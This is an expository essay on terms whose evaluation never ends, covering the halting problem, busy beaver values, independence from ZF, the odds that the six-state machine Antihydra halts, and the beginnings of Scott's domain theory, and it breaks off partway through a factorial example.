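# Mathematical terms that never evaluate: what they mean, what credence to give them, and how to decide

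## How a term can fail to have a value

In mathematics and computer science, a term is an expression that stands for something. For example, 2+3 stands for 5, and a program together with its input stands for the program's output. Evaluating a term means rewriting it by fixed rules until no rule applies. For some terms this process never ends, as when a program loops forever. Two other failures are easily confused with this one. A number can be definite although no general method calculates it, and a yes-or-no question can have an answer that cannot be proved from the accepted axioms of mathematics. Logicians, computer scientists and philosophers have proposed several ways of giving such terms a meaning, or at least a probability, and it is hard to compare the proposals without first distinguishing these failures.

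### Reduction and normal form

Logicians call the step-by-step rewriting of a term reduction. The classic setting is the lambda calculus, a notation for functions that Alonzo Church developed in the 1930s. *The Lambda Calculus*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, starts with the polynomial x² − 2x + 5. Written as a function, it is λx[x² − 2x + 5], where λx marks x as the input. Applying the function to 2 means replacing x with 2, which gives 2² − 2·2 + 5. Arithmetic reduces this to 4 − 4 + 5, and then to 5. No rule applies to 5, so 5 is a normal form and is taken as the value of the original term.

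The substitution rule also produces terms without a normal form. Let ω be λx[xx], the function that applies its input to itself, and apply ω to ω. Substituting ω for x in xx gives ωω again, so evaluation never ends, like the program `while true: continue`.

Whether a term has a value depends on the term and not on the order of the steps, although some orders never reach a value that exists. Suppose a function returns its first input and discards its second, and its inputs are a and ωω. Applying the outer function first gives a at once, but trying to finish ωω first never gives anything. Always reducing the leftmost reducible part finds a normal form whenever there is one, and no term has two different normal forms, apart from the names of its variables.

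Much of the theory uses Turing machines instead of lambda terms. A Turing machine has a finite table of rules (its "states") for reading and writing symbols on an unlimited tape, one step at a time. Each step is a reduction, and a halted machine is in normal form.

### The halting problem

An exact loop is easy to spot, but a run can be endless without ever repeating itself. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, describe a program that prints one digit for every pair of twin primes (primes two apart) that it finds. If the pairs run out, the program prints nothing more, but it never enters a loop because it keeps testing larger numbers. There is a short proof that no single test can report in finite time, for every program and every input, whether the run will end.

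Suppose there were one, a subroutine H. Given a program p and an input x, H always finishes, with "yes" if p halts on x and "no" if it does not. Programs are just text, so a program can serve as input, even to itself. Now build a program q that takes a program p as its input and calls H to find out whether p halts when its input is p. If H returns "yes", q goes into an infinite loop. If H returns "no", q halts at once. Then run q on q:

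- If H returned "yes" for q on q, then q loops on q, and H was wrong.
- If H returned "no" for q on q, then q halts on q, and H was wrong again.

H fails on at least one case, whatever H is. Nothing in the argument depends on the programming language.

Textbooks usually credit this proof to Alan Turing's 1936 paper. Hamkins and Nenu point out that the paper contains neither the halting problem nor the self-referential argument, and that Turing designed his machines to run forever, printing the digits of a number. Turing proved that no algorithm decides whether a program prints infinitely many digits, or whether it ever prints a given symbol. The second question is easily translated into the halting problem. Stephen Kleene published the familiar argument in 1952, and Martin Davis published the name "halting problem" in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think it is reasonable to give Turing qualified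 credit.

The theorem rules out a single method that decides, for every program, whether it halts. For any one program, either the algorithm that just prints "halts" or the one that just prints "never halts" gives the right answer. The theorem does not show that there is any particular program for which we cannot find out whether it halts.

### Definite quantities that no algorithm computes

The halting problem also makes some functions on the whole numbers impossible to compute. The best-known example is the busy beaver function, S(n), which the mathematician Tibor Radó defined in 1962. S(n) is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n states and two symbols can take before halting, if it starts on a blank tape. There are only finitely many such machines for each n, so S(n) is always an ordinary whole number. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs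 and colleagues, 2025) proved that S(5) is 47,176,870. But no algorithm produces S(n) for every n. If one did, we could solve the halting problem for these machines by running each one for S(n) steps, since a machine still running after that will never stop.

The same difficulty arises with a single real number, Gregory Chaitin's halting probability Ω. Ω is the probability that a program halts when each of its bits is chosen by a fair coin toss and it runs on a universal machine whose programs mark their own end. *The Halting Probability Omega* explains that each halting program of K bits contributes 1/2^K to Ω, and that the first N bits of Ω would be enough to determine which programs of up to N bits halt. Given those bits, one could run all programs in parallel and add up the contributions of those that halt, until the total passed the number formed by the N bits. Any program of N bits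 or fewer still running at that point would never halt, because its halting would add at least 1/2^N and push the total above Ω.

S and Ω have precise, non-circular definitions, but no procedure computes every value of S or every digit of Ω. "Uncomputable" therefore describes an infinite family of values or an infinite string of digits. A single whole number such as S(6) can't be uncomputable, because some program prints it, whether or not anyone can identify that program.

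### Statements independent of a theory

A statement is independent of a consistent theory if the theory neither proves nor refutes it. Independence is therefore relative to a particular set of axioms, usually those of Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard theory of the natural numbers, or Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), the standard basis for most of mathematics.

Kurt Gödel's two incompleteness theorems guarantee that such statements exist. They apply to any consistent theory that contains a modest amount of arithmetic and whose axioms a mechanical procedure can recognise. By the first theorem, in J. Barkley Rosser's 1936 form, every such theory has a statement in its language that it can neither prove nor refute. By the second, no such theory can prove its own consistency.

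Gödel's proof constructs a sentence G that is provably equivalent, inside the theory, to "there is no proof of G in this theory". If the theory proved G, it could also prove that this proof exists, which would refute G, so a consistent theory cannot prove G. Gödel needed an assumption slightly stronger than consistency to show that the theory does not refute G either, and Rosser removed that assumption by modifying the sentence. *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, warns against confusing two senses of "undecidable". Logicians use the word both for a single sentence that a theory neither proves nor refutes and for an infinite class of questions that no algorithm answers.

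*The Busy Beaver Competition* (Michel 2009) shows how the two senses are connected. Suppose PA proved "this machine never halts" for every machine that in fact never halts. Then we could decide whether any machine halts by alternating between two searches. One simulates the machine until it halts, and the other lists the theorems of PA until it finds a proof that the machine never halts. One of the searches would always succeed, so the halting problem would be solvable, which it is not. Some machines therefore run forever without PA being able to prove it, and the same is true of ZF.

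Such a machine can list the theorems of ZF one after another and halt if it reaches a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZF cannot prove this, because it would then prove its own consistency, which the second incompleteness theorem forbids. And if ZF proves no false statement of the form "this machine halts", it cannot prove that the machine halts either. A machine that literally lists theorems takes many states, so programmers look for shortcuts. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) presents a machine with 7,910 states, and Blanchard and colleagues cite a later one with 748.

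All three failures occur with that later machine. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, ZF does not decide whether it halts, and ZF cannot determine S(748), which is a definite value of an uncomputable function.

### Which statements a finite search can settle

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, classify statements by whether observation can verify or falsify them. A statement is verifiable if, when it is true, we can eventually observe that it is true. The standard example is "This program halts", because if the program does halt, we can find out by running it and waiting. Logicians call this class Σ1. Its statements have the form "there is an x such that…", followed by a condition that can be checked in finite time.

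If a falsifiable statement is false, a finite computation can show that it is. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, is falsifiable because a single counterexample would refute it and a computer can test each even number in turn. Falsifiable statements form the class Π1. They have the form "for every x, …", followed by a condition that can be checked in finitely many steps for each x. Blanchard and colleagues note that any Π1 statement can be turned into the claim that some machine never halts. For Goldbach's conjecture, a 25-state machine that searches for a counterexample already exists.

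Other statements cannot be settled either way by a finite search. "There are infinitely many primes" means that for every number n there is a prime larger than n. Listing primes can't confirm this, because the list might be about to end, and finding a long gap can't refute it, because another prime might come after the gap. This is a Π2 statement, which has the form "for every x there is a y". Each further alternation of "for every" and "there is" moves a statement up one level in the arithmetical hierarchy.

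Euclid proved the statement anyway. Every prime factor of n!+1 is larger than n, so a search for the next prime never has to go beyond n!+1. With that limit built in, the statement becomes falsifiable. The levels describe what a blind search can settle, not how hard a statement is to prove.

Checking ever larger finite portions of a higher statement can also mislead systematically. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's example is the claim that some number x is at least as large as every number y. If x and y are both restricted to the numbers up to a million, the claim is true, because x can be a million. It is also true for any other limit, but false when there is no limit.

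### The asymmetry of halting

If a program halts, the record of its steps is a finite calculation that anyone can check line by line, and this record is a proof that the program halts. Even Robinson arithmetic, a theory with seven simple axioms and no principle of induction, proves every true statement of the form "this program halts".

A program that runs forever leaves no such record. After a billion steps, an observer knows only that it did not halt within a billion steps. A proof that it never halts has to come from reasoning about the program, and sometimes such a proof can be found. To establish S(5), Blanchard and colleagues had to show which five-state machines run forever. General methods handled most of these machines, but 13 needed individual proofs.

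Because of this asymmetry, if a program's halting is independent of PA or ZF, the program runs forever. If it halted, a record of its run would give a proof in the theory that it halts. The Gödel sentence is true, given consistency, for the same reason, since it also amounts to the claim that a certain search never succeeds.

A consistent theory can prove that a program halts when it actually runs forever. For example, if PA is consistent, then by the second incompleteness theorem it remains consistent when we add the axiom "PA is inconsistent". The enlarged theory proves that a search for a contradiction in PA will end, but the search never ends. We therefore want the theory to be sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, so that a proof of halting establishes that the program halts as surely as running it to completion would.

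ZF cannot use this reasoning to prove that its own contradiction-searching machine runs forever, because the premise that ZF leaves some statement unproved cannot be proved in ZF. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, so a proof of that premise would also prove that ZF is consistent. Someone who concludes that the machine never halts is therefore relying on a belief in ZF's consistency that ZF does not prove. That belief may be very well founded, but it is the source of the uncertainty about whether the machine halts.

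Higher up the hierarchy, the inference fails. Goodstein's theorem is that certain sequences of natural numbers all eventually reach 0. Reuben Goodstein proved it in 1944 by methods that go beyond PA, and in 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that PA cannot prove it. PA can still prove, by calculation, that each individual sequence reaches 0. The theorem is true and its negation is false, yet both are independent of PA, so independence alone doesn't settle truth here. The situation can be worse outside arithmetic. The continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, is independent of ZFC (ZF with the axiom of choice), and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no indication whether it is true, false or without a truth value.

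### Why new rules leave cases over

A mechanical reduction rule can rewrite ωω, and any other term whose reduction returns to an earlier state, to a marker for "no value". But a mechanical rule that did this for all endless terms, and no others, would be the subroutine H again.

Adding a missing statement to the axioms settles that statement but leaves others undecided. ZF plus "ZF is consistent" proves that the machine searching ZF for a contradiction runs forever, but it cannot prove the same about the machine searching the enlarged theory. *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) describes the sequence of theories produced by repeating this step, each strictly stronger than the one before. None of them is complete, and neither is any other consistent extension whose axioms a machine can recognise.

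Turing tried carrying the process past all the finite stages. In 1962 Solomon Feferman used a stronger kind of axiom at each stage, to the effect that whatever the previous theory proves is true. He showed that every true statement of arithmetic becomes provable along some such sequence of theories, and Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger give new proofs of this in *Feferman's completeness theorem* (2024). The result doesn't provide a method for finding out which statements are true, because different statements can need different sequences, and no single computable sequence proves even all the true Π1 statements. The known constructions describe the axioms in a contrived way, and one can recognise the description as harmless only if one already knows the target statement to be true. Some single paths through the possible stages do yield all of arithmetic, but *On the hierarchy of natural theories*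 (2021) notes that identifying such a path is harder than identifying the arithmetical truths themselves.

Chaitin's Ω shows how little a fixed set of axioms determines. *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness* states that if ZFC is sound about arithmetic, it determines only finitely many bits of Ω, whichever universal machine defines the number. Robert Solovay built a universal machine for which, according to *From Heisenberg to Goedel via Chaitin*, ZFC determines no bits. Essentially the only way to get more bits is to add them as axioms.

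Some theories avoid incompleteness because they are too weak to describe programs in general. Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is complete and has a decision procedure, as does the elementary theory of the real numbers. No consistent theory that can describe arbitrary computations is both complete and decidable.

Three programs have each been running for a billion steps. The first is `while true: continue`, which a one-line proof shows will never halt. The second is searching ZF for a contradiction, and we expect it to continue because we trust the foundations of mathematics. The third is Antihydra, a six-state machine. According to Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math*, it almost certainly never halts, but researchers have no proof, so expecting it to continue is an informed guess. What, if anything, does a term mean when its evaluation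 never ends? What should a reasoner with finite time believe about such a term, and do when something depends on it?

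## Small programs whose halting is unresolved, and the odds that they halt

Researchers know which Turing machines with up to five states halt on a blank tape, but they have not been able to settle the question for some six-state machines, including Antihydra. Without a proof, they estimate the odds of halting.

### Settling the five-state machines

S(5), often written BB(5), is the longest run of any five-state machine that halts. To prove that it is 47,176,870 steps, Blanchard and colleagues had to classify every five-state machine. There are about 16.7 trillion ways to fill in a five-state table, but many differ only in the names of the states or in entries the machine never reaches. The team avoided these duplicates by starting with an empty table and running the machine until it reached a missing entry. They then created one new machine for each useful way of filling that entry, and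 repeated the process. This gave 181,385,789 machines.

Each machine went through a series of programs called deciders. A decider returns HALT, NONHALT or UNKNOWN, and a machine that gets UNKNOWN goes on to the next decider. The halting theorem does not rule out deciders, because a program that may return UNKNOWN can always finish and never be wrong.

Almost all the deciders look for a set of configurations (the tape contents, head position and state) that includes the starting configuration but no halting one. The set must also be closed, meaning that one step from any member leads to another member. A machine that starts inside such a set can never leave it, so it never halts. The set can contain many configurations the machine never visits, which often makes it easier to describe than the run itself.

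Skelet #1, one of the 13 machines that the deciders could not settle, behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps and then enters a loop. The team wrote the whole argument, including the list of machines, in Coq (now Rocq), a program that checks every step of a proof. In 1990 Allen Brady, who had proved that S(4) is 107, predicted that nobody would ever prove the value of S(5). Blanchard's team now make the same prediction about S(6).

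### Machines that search ZF for a contradiction

A machine that halts only if ZF is inconsistent can loop through strings of symbols in order of length. It checks whether each string is a valid proof, in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule of logic. The machine halts if the string is a valid proof that 0 = 1, and otherwise goes on to the next string. Its states have to encode this program, including a description of the axioms, while the tape holds the string being tested.

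If ZF is consistent, it cannot prove that this machine runs forever, and in some nonstandard models of arithmetic the machine halts at a step beyond every ordinary number. ZF then also cannot prove the value of S(n) for any n at or above the machine's number of states. Programmers have competed to build such machines with fewer states. The table lists selected records from the *Logical independence* page of BusyBeaverWiki, the wiki of the online community that settled S(5).

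| States | Date | Who found it | AI help and formal checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson | No known formal check |
| 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear | No known formal check |
| 636 | August 2024 | Rohan Ridenour | No known formal check |
| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew Wade | No known formal check |
| 335 | 11 October 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid | No known formal check |
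| 254 | 13 October 2026 | Mira | Found with ChatGPT; Ketchersid formalised it in Rocq with Claude |
| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer | Found with ChatGPT; formalised in Rocq with GPT and Claude |
| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov | Formalised in Rocq with Claude |

It took nine years to get from 748 states to 432, and ten days in October 2026 to get from 335 to 215.

Some of the savings came from better compilers, which translate an ordinary program into a table of states. Others came from changing the theory, since the machine can search any theory that is consistent exactly when ZF is. Wade left out the axiom of regularity, which forbids sets that contain themselves. Glazer's machine searches a theory that theHigherGeometer (2026) called surprisingly small in a Mastodon post. The theory apparently has just one axiom schema, a template that produces infinitely many axioms.

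Formal checking matters here because running the machine would not reveal a bug. A faulty machine might also run forever, but ZF could easily prove that it does. The 7,910-state machine searches for a counterexample to a statement by the logician Harvey Friedman. Its weakness is that Friedman has not published a proof that the statement is independent.

ZF can prove the value of S(5), so the first value it cannot prove lies between S(6) and S(215). Aaronson conjectured that ZF cannot prove the value of S(20), and that PA cannot prove the value of S(10). A smaller machine, with 192 states, appeared in November 2026. According to theHigherGeometer (2026), a contributor used GPT-6 Astra to find it, and it halts only if New Foundations, a different set theory, is inconsistent. ZF can prove that New Foundations is consistent, and therefore that this machine never halts. PA is too weak to prove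 either, so it cannot prove the value of S(192).

The number of states in a machine is a poor guide to how hard it is to decide whether the machine halts. Nobody has settled Antihydra, which has six states, but a machine with 744 states has been settled. *Three announcements* (Aaronson, 2016) reported this larger machine, which halts only if the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is false. Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026, so the machine never halts. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), the proof fills 17.4 million lines of the formal language Lean, and six proof checkers accept it.

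### How Antihydra works

Antihydra's run has a short arithmetical description, which BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* sets out. Write A(a, b) for a tape with a block of a ones, then a single 0, then a block of b ones, with the head just to the right of the last one and the machine in its fifth state. From a blank tape, Antihydra reaches A(0, 4) in 11 steps. After that it follows three rules:

- If b is even, A(a, b) becomes A(a + 2, 3b/2 + 2).
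- If b is odd and a is at least 1, A(a, b) becomes A(a − 1, (3b + 3)/2).
- If b is odd and a is 0, the machine halts.

Each use of a rule is one "rule step", which takes many steps of the underlying machine.

| Rule steps | a | b | b is | Machine steps so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | even | 11 |
| 1 | 2 | 8 | even | 58 |
| 2 | 4 | 14 | even | 169 |
| 3 | 6 | 23 | odd | 419 |
| 4 | 5 | 36 | even | 919 |
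| 5 | 7 | 56 | even | 2,128 |
| 6 | 9 | 86 | even | 4,841 |

The number a rises by 2 whenever b is even and falls by 1 whenever b is odd. The machine halts if there have ever been more than twice as many odd values of b as even ones. Adding 4 to every b gives a simpler sequence with the same pattern of odd and even. It starts at x = 8, and each new x is 3x/2, rounded down: 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90 and so on.

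The rules resemble those of the Collatz conjecture, which says that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. The science writer Ben Brubaker explains in *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra* that researchers know of no exact link between the two problems, so a proof about one would not automatically settle the other. Both are hard for similar reasons, and methods that worked on one would be promising for the other. Antihydra is also related to a question Kurt Mahler asked about the fractional parts of the numbers ξ(3/2)^n, which BusyBeaverWiki describes as a long-standing open problem.

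Not every machine has a description like this, and people used to find these descriptions by hand. Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues at Google DeepMind automated the search in *At the Limits of Computability* (2026). Their system simulates a machine for five million steps and collects the tape patterns that recur. The language model Gemini 3.1 Pro then writes a short program to predict the next block lengths from the current ones, and can test it on tapes the machine has not produced.

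Antihydra shows why those extra trials are necessary. In its actual run, b has never been odd while a was 0, so rules that fit the run perfectly could still lack the halting rule. Without it, they would wrongly predict a block of −1 ones when a is 0 and b is odd. Starting the machine with a = 0 and b = 9 makes it halt, which reveals the missing rule. The last stage is a proof in Lean that the rules match the machine exactly.

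The system searched 1,094 unsettled six-state machines and found and verified rules for eleven that had no documented analysis. Like Antihydra, each halts if and only if a short arithmetical process reaches a halting case. Dos Santos and colleagues did not determine whether any of them halts.

Other researchers have been using AI to settle six-state machines outright. BusyBeaverWiki's monthly research digest, *TMBR* (2026), reports a clear rise in solved machines in September 2026 and attributes much of it to AI solvers. By 30 October, 608 machines remained unsolved, counting equivalent machines once, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*.

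### The random-walk estimate

Nobody has found a usable pattern in whether b is odd or even. Suppose, then, that each new b is odd or even with equal probability, like a coin toss. The counter a then follows a random walk that goes up 2 or down 1, and halting corresponds to the walk reaching −1. Let P(n) be the probability that the walk ever reaches −1 if it starts at n. Its next position is n − 1 or n + 2, so

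P(n) = ½P(n − 1) + ½P(n + 2).

To solve this, try P(n) = r^n. Dividing by r^(n−1) and doubling gives 2r = 1 + r³, which factorises as (r − 1)(r² + r − 1) = 0. The roots are 1, (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618, and −(√5 + 1)/2 ≈ −1.618. The general solution is therefore

P(n) = c₀(0.618…)^n + c₁ + c₂(−1.618…)^n.

Three facts fix the constants. A probability can't grow without limit, so c₂ is 0. The walk rises by half a unit per step on average, so a walk that starts very high almost certainly never gets down to −1. P(n) must therefore approach 0 as n grows, which makes c₁ equal to 0. Finally, a walk at −1 has already arrived, so P(−1) = 1 and c₀ = (√5 − 1)/2. This leaves

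P(n) = ((√5 − 1)/2)^(n+1).

At the start a is 0, and the formula gives a halting probability of 0.618. Someone who trusted the coin model and knew only that a was 0 should have bet on Antihydra halting. But the first three values of b were even, which raised a to 6 and lowered the probability to about 3%.

Researchers have since simulated 2^38 rule steps, about 275 billion. By then b has some 48 billion digits, a is above 2^37, and the probability of halting later is less than about 10^(−28,723,042,565). Blanchard and colleagues had given about 10^(−224,394,395), using a smaller value of a from earlier in the run. They call it "probviously" true that Antihydra never halts, using the mathematician John Conway's blend of "probabilistic" and "obvious".

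### What the number measures

Antihydra is deterministic, so its rules and starting point fix every later value of b and whether it ever halts. This raises the question of what the probability of 10^(−28,723,042,565) refers to.

One answer comes from looking at many starting values at once. In the simpler sequence, x becomes 3x/2 rounded down. Starting from 0, 1, 2 and 3, the first two values are even-even, odd-odd, even-odd and odd-even, so each possible pattern occurs exactly once. For any length k, each of the 2^k patterns of odd and even likewise comes from exactly one starting value between 0 and 2^k − 1. If the starting value is chosen at random from that range, the first k values are odd or even exactly as in k fair coin tosses. The random walk therefore gives the exact share of these starting values for which the counter reaches −1 within k steps.

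Antihydra starts only from x = 8, and a single starting value can behave quite differently from the average. If x starts at 1, it stays at 1, because 1.5 rounds down to 1. Every value is then odd, so the counter falls at every step and eventually reaches −1 however high it starts, even at 2^37, where the formula gives a chance of practically zero. This case is easy to recognise, and nobody has found anything comparable for x = 8.

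A sensible credence that Antihydra halts is therefore much higher than 10^(−28,723,042,565). That figure assumes that the odd and even values are as patternless as they look. The assumption could be wrong, or the simulation could contain a bug, and either is far more likely than that figure. Almost all of a sensible credence in halting comes from the possibility of a hidden pattern, and the random walk does not measure how likely such a pattern is.

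### Should unexplained digits count as random?

Number theorists often get good results by reasoning as if unexplained patterns were random. For example, a number near n is prime with probability about 1/ln n. If n and n + 2 were prime independently, both would be prime with probability about 1/(ln n)². The two events are not quite independent, since n + 2 is odd whenever n is. Correcting for this, and for divisibility by 3, 5 and the other primes, multiplies the estimate by about 1.32. Actual counts of twin primes agree closely with the corrected estimate.

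In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu tried to turn this habit into a theory. If a reasoner knows of no connection between two quantities, the default estimate for the average of their product is the product of their averages. The reasoner can revise the estimate when someone points out a connection, as with the twin primes. They asked for an algorithm that would make such estimates, improve them when given good arguments, and ignore spurious arguments. They listed properties it should have and found no existing candidate with all of them. A 2024 follow-up, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, argues that such an algorithm should not be able to predict its own errors, and describes obstacles to making even its average error zero.

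Neyman's *A Computational No-Coincidence Principle* (2025) addresses cases where the default estimate is badly wrong. It conjectures that, for a certain class of circuits, a property that would be an outrageous coincidence in a random circuit always has a short explanation that a program can check. The conjecture concerns circuits, not endless runs. Applied loosely to Antihydra, it would mean that if the machine does halt, there is a reason that could be found.

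The presumption of independence sometimes gives the wrong answer. It implies that a³ + b³ = c³ has infinitely many solutions in positive whole numbers, but Leonhard Euler showed in the eighteenth century that there are none. There are about N³ ways to choose positive whole numbers a, b and c up to N, and a³ + b³ − c³ is typically about the size of N³. If it behaved randomly, it would be 0 about once in N³ tries, so each doubling of N should add roughly the same number of solutions. This estimate ignores the equation's algebraic structure.

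Blanchard and colleagues warn that bad probabilistic models can predict with probability 1 that a Turing machine halts even though researchers have proved that it doesn't. Skelet #1 runs chaotically for 10^51 steps before it enters a loop, so a long irregular stretch does not guarantee that the irregularity will continue.

Brubaker describes another surprise in the five-state champion, which repeatedly transforms a number and halts when the result leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 3. A third of all numbers do, so about three rounds would be typical, but the champion takes 15. If the remainders were random, the chance of lasting that long would be well under 1%. This is weaker evidence against the random model than it looks, because the champion was singled out from 181 million machines for running the longest before halting. Allowing for selection barely changes Antihydra's odds of halting.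 The corresponding list has about 33 billion six-state machines, and multiplying the estimate by 33 billion adds only about ten to an exponent of minus 28 billion.

A hidden pattern would also have to favour odd values strongly to make Antihydra halt. If the long-run share of odd values is p, the counter changes by 2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p per step on average, which is negative only if p is above two thirds. In the simulations the share is close to one half, and a slight bias towards odd values would still leave the machine running forever. To halt, it would need a huge run of mostly odd values, and there has been no sign of one in 275 billion steps. That is a good reason to expect it to run forever, and a better one than the size of the exponent. One of the few established facts about Antihydra's sequence is that it does not produce a Sturmian word, which is the simplest kind of sequence that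 never settles into repetition.

The coin model does not always give such lopsided odds. One six-state machine has an estimated 3/5 chance of falling into a repeating pattern and a 2/5 chance of halting, according to BusyBeaverWiki. That machine's behaviour alone will hardly test the estimate. Checking such estimates would require collecting many of them and seeing whether events given a 2/5 chance happen about two times in five.

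### Running time as evidence

When nobody has found rules for a machine, the main evidence about whether it halts is that it is still running. Running for t steps without halting can't make a program less likely to run forever, because a program that never halts is certain to get that far and one that halts might not. How much it raises the probability depends on how long halting programs tend to run.

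The community has simulated every unsettled six-state machine for 10^13 steps, but a machine can run far longer than that and still halt. The current six-state champion, which the contributor mxdys found in June 2025, halts after more than 2↑↑↑5 steps. The value of a tower of exponents 2^2^2^… with 65,536 twos is the number of twos in a second tower, whose value is 2↑↑↑5. No step-by-step simulation could distinguish this machine from one that never halts. Researchers know that it halts because they found rules that let them skip enormous numbers of steps.

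Cristian Calude and Michael Stay, in *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* (2008), argue that late halting is nevertheless rare. Suppose a program of N bits halts after t steps. Running it and counting the steps gives t, so t has a description only slightly longer than N bits. Most numbers much larger than 2^N have no description that short, so possible halting times beyond that point are sparse.

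To get a probability from this, Calude and Stay assume a computable probability distribution over running times. They can then calculate, for any k, a time T after which a program still running has less than a 2^(−k) chance of ever halting.

The result depends heavily on that assumption. If we drop it and simply count programs, no computable rule can give, for every program length N and every threshold, a time T such that the share of programs halting after T is below the threshold. There are at most 2^N programs of N bits, so if the share that halts after T is below 2^(−N), no N-bit program halts after T. An algorithm that found such a T for every N would therefore solve the halting problem.

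The odds of halting also depend on the type of machine. *The Halting Problem Is Decidable on a Set of Asymptotic Probability One* (2006), by Joel David Hamkins and Alexei Miasnikov, describes an algorithm that correctly decides halting for almost all Turing machines with many states, provided the tape has a left end. In a table filled in at random, each new state is as likely to move the head left as right. As the number of states grows, the head almost always falls off the left end before the machine enters any state twice, so most of these machines stop early for a reason that has little to do with what they compute. The argument does not apply to the busy beaver machines, whose tape is endless in both directions.

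Changing how we write programs can have the same effect. Given any programming language, we can define a new one in which each m-bit program from the old language is written with m ones in front of it, and every other string means "halt at once". Only one in 2^m strings of 2m bits is then a program from the old language, so the answer "halts" is right for almost every string. The new language can still express every program the old one could, and the hard cases are just as hard.

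This trick makes programs longer. *Generic Algorithms for Halting Problem and Optimal Machines Revisited* (Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen, 2016) considers languages whose programs are at most a fixed number of bits longer than their equivalents in any other language. For these languages, no algorithm's failure rate falls to zero as programs get longer.

Running time is especially weak evidence about the machine that searches ZF for a contradiction. It tries strings in order of length, and even a proof of a few hundred symbols comes after more strings than any computer could check. The coin model doesn't help either, because we have no reason to treat the last line of a proof as a random formula. The main reason to be confident that this machine never halts is that mathematicians have used the axioms for a century, including in long and difficult arguments, and found no contradiction.

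## Domain theory: adding a value that means "no answer"

We can estimate the odds that Antihydra halts without saying what its output is if it doesn't. Domain theory, which the logician Dana Scott began to develop in 1969, adds an element, ⊥ (pronounced "bottom"), to the ordinary values and assigns it to any program that never halts.

Scott developed the approach with the computer scientist Christopher Strachey. Their paper *Toward a Mathematical Semantics for Computer Languages* (1971) starts by distinguishing numerals, which are strings of symbols, from the numbers they stand for. Two rules give the meaning of a long binary numeral: writing a 0 at the end doubles the number, and writing a 1 doubles it and adds one. The meaning of the whole numeral therefore comes from the meanings of its parts. Scott and Strachey wanted the meaning of a program to depend in the same way only on the meanings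 of its commands. Each command would stand for a function from the state of the machine before the command to its state afterwards.

Loops make this difficult. One of their examples is a command that repeats an action as long as a test succeeds, then exits. Let L(s) be the final state if the loop starts in state s. If the test succeeds, L(s) equals L(s′), where s′ is the state after one round of the action. Because L appears on both sides, this is an equation to solve, and it may have more than one solution. If the test always succeeds and the action changes nothing, the equation becomes L(s) = L(s), which every function satisfies. Other recursive programs lead to equations with no solution, such as f(n) = f(n) + 1. These two programs are easy to write, and they run forever.

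### Ordering values by information

Adding ⊥ to the natural numbers gives a set with the elements ⊥, 0, 1, 2 and so on. The notation x ⊑ y means that y includes all the information in x. In this set, ⊥ ⊑ n for every number n, and x ⊑ x for every element x, but no other pairs are related. Neither 5 ⊑ 7 nor 7 ⊑ 5 holds, because 5 and 7 are different complete answers. Domain theorists call this a flat domain because all the numbers sit at the same level above ⊥.

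Scott and Strachey read x ⊑ y as "x approximates y", meaning that x is a less complete version of y, which we could improve to y without changing anything already definite. They warn that this has nothing to do with x being close to y. They also add a top element, ⊤, for "overdefined" values, though they admit that its use is less obvious, and many later accounts leave it out.

We extend the same order to functions by writing f ⊑ g if f(x) ⊑ g(x) for every x. Then g agrees with f wherever f gives a number, and may also give numbers where f gives ⊥.

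A function f is monotone if x ⊑ y always implies f(x) ⊑ f(y), so a more defined input never gives a less defined or conflicting output. Programs compute monotone functions. If a program returns 7 before its input arrives, it can't change that output afterwards.

Scott also required functions to be continuous. Suppose x₀ ⊑ x₁ ⊑ x₂ ⊑ … is a sequence of better and better approximations, and x is its limit, the least element above them all. A monotone function f is continuous if f(x) is the limit of the sequence f(x₀), f(x₁), f(x₂), …. On a flat domain every monotone function is continuous, because such a sequence can change only once, from ⊥ to a number.

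The continuity requirement matters when the inputs are functions. Let T be a test that returns 1 if a function g gives a number for every n, and ⊥ otherwise. T is monotone. Now let g return 0 for every n, and let gₖ agree with g up to k and give ⊥ afterwards. T(gₖ) is ⊥ for every k, but T(g) is 1, so T is not continuous. No program computes T, because it would have to check infinitely many values before answering. A continuous function gives a definite answer only if some finite amount of information about the input is enough to determine that answer.

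### Recursion as a least fixed point

The factorial function has a recursive definition: fact(0) = 1, and fact(n) = n × fact(n − 1) when n is above 0. Let F be the operation that turns any function f into the function

F(f)(n) = 1 if n = 0, and n × f(n − 1) if n > 0.

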